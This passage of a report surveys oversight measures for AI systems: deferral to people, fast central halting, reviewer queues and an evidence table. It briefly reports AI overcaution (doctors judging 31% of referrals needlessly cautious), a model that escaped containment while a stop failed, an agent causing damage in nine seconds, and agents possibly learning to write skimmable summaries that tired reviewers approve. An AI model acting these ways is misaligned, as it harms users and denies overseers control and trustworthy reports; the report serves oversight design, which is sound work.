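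The calculation is only as accurate as the measured distance. A backup that uses the same cameras as the main system may miss the same pedestrian. A simple function can also be dangerous, as MCAS was when it acted on one faulty sensor. The evidence for simple backups is strong where the physics is well understood and the sensors are separate. The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision system, for example, has saved pilots in real flights. A simple backup for an AI agent is much harder to find, because no small verified program can take over a half-finished negotiation with a supplier. The agent's equivalent is usually to stop and undo what it has done.

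#### Knowing when to defer

An AI that acts alone on most cases can still pass some to a person. To decide which, an organisation can compare the expected cost of each choice. Let e be the chance that the AI is wrong on a case, r the chance that a person would be wrong on it, L the cost of an error and d the cost of the person's time. Passing the case on is worthwhile if

e > r + d ÷ L

If an error costs as much as 1,000 reviews and the human reviewer would be wrong 0.5% of the time, the AI should refer any case where its own chance of error is above 0.6%. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold would be 0.1%. A less reliable reviewer should therefore receive fewer cases, which a company can easily forget if it regards referral as the cautious choice.

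Leibig and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked for Vara, tested deferral on stored mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Alone, the AI was less accurate than the average radiologist. When it decided only the cases it was confident about and radiologists decided the rest, the combination found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than radiologists alone and correctly cleared one percentage point more of the healthy women. The AI handled 63% of the examinations. The study simulated this using the radiologists' past decisions. In a real clinic, radiologists would know that the AI was not confident about any of the cases left to them, and might read those cases differently.

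Deferral depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. In Princeton's tests, AI agents did not reliably improve at this, so the mammogram result may not carry over to them. An AI can also defer too often. In Doctronic's pilot, doctors considered 31% of the AI's referrals, or about 9 in every 100 cases, overly cautious. The company can adjust the AI to refer fewer cases, but it would then need to check whether the AI had also stopped making some necessary referrals.

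#### Fast central halting

When an AI acts alone in many places at once, an organisation needs a way to stop all of it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research models and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* that the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it does not. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay, which occurs because the software stores permissions for a short time.

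If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. This default suits research, which can wait, but it would be dangerous in a moving car, which has to reach a minimal risk condition before its software stops. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, but the company's public services have separate arrangements.

A halt order limits how long an AI can keep doing damage, but only once the problem has been detected. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an automatic stop failed, and a run that had already set off an alert continued for two and a half hours. A working 35-second stop would have removed most of that time, but it could not have shortened the wait for the alert. It also would not have saved PocketOS, whose agent did its damage in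 nine seconds. Permissions limit what an AI can do before anyone reacts.

The evidence for Control Room is OpenAI's own description, but halting is easy to test. A company could automatically run 3,000 practice halts on harmless jobs. If none failed, then by the rule of three, halting probably fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

### When the measures conflict

Most measures for teams slow the work down, and a reviewer can handle only so much. Suppose requests arrive at random and a review takes 30 seconds on average, so that one person can handle 120 an hour. A standard formula for queues gives the average time from request to decision, in hours, as

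1 ÷ (120 − requests per hour)

| Requests per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1 minute |
| 108 | 5 minutes |
| 118 | 30 minutes |
| 120 or more | Grows without limit |

When a reviewer is already busy 90% of the time, a small increase in requests can make the queue unmanageable. Reviewers then tend to clear it by checking less carefully, which hides the problem. Reid and colleagues say the main concerns about groups of agents include oversight becoming saturated faster than people can intervene. Adding reviewers helps, but the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of trained staff. Beyond some volume, an organisation has to rely on permissions and automatic checks for most actions and reserve human review for the few that can't be undone.

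Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training an agent on its users' approvals could reward it for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, because tired reviewers approve them. Nobody has shown that this happens with approvals, but the risk is a good reason not to count an approval as proof that the work was correct.

Measuring reviewers' attention can backfire too. An organisation can track whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving just as many, which may mean they have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this tracking is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a case open while doing something else. Near-miss reporting also depends on staff trusting that the organisation won't use their reports against them.

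Klein and colleagues noticed a trade-off between adaptability and predictability. The more an AI adjusts to each user, the harder it is for the user to predict what it will do next. Improving a model also makes its behavior harder to predict, so a team may do better with a few well-explained updates than with constant small ones. An AI acting alone has no partner who needs to predict its behavior, but each update still makes some earlier test results out of date.

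Several measures work only on agents that an organisation has authority over. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. For example, an airline can halt its own refund agent at once, but it can halt a partner's agent only if their agreement allows it. It has no way to halt an unknown party's agent that it meets on the open internet.

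In the table, "both" means that a measure is useful with or without a person in the task.

| Measure | Arrangement | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Both | Fairly strong: benchmark tests show protection at a modest cost |
| Reversible actions | Both | Strong in ordinary computing, with little measurement for AI agents |
| Independent monitoring | Both | Moderate: one large company test, on obvious dangers |
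| Near-miss reporting | Both | Fifty years of use in aviation, but no controlled comparison |
| Staged release | Both | Finds common faults; early results from Utah come from a company's own doctors |
| Predictable behaviour | Team | Moderate: experiments on AI updates |
| Ability to redirect the AI | Team | Weak: mostly argument |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Team | Moderate: reduces reliance on wrong advice, and sometimes on right advice |
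| Fewer, better-chosen approvals | Team | Mixed |
| Planted errors | Team, and partly an AI alone | Moderate: experiments on visual search, few on AI supervision |
| Rotation and breaks | Team | Weak: a very large trial of reading order found no benefit |
| Practice without AI | Team | Weak: signs of lost skill, but no test of how much practice prevents it |
| Reviewer separate from beneficiary | Team, and auditors of an AI alone | Strong for pollution audits, untested for AI |
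| Operating limits | AI alone | Strong if a barrier or ordinary software enforces them, weaker if the AI must |
| Simple backup controller | AI alone | Strong for well-understood machines, with no close equivalent for AI agents |
| Deferral to a person | AI alone | Promising on stored mammograms, doubtful for AI agents |
| Fast central halting | AI alone | Weak: a company's description, after an earlier stop failed |
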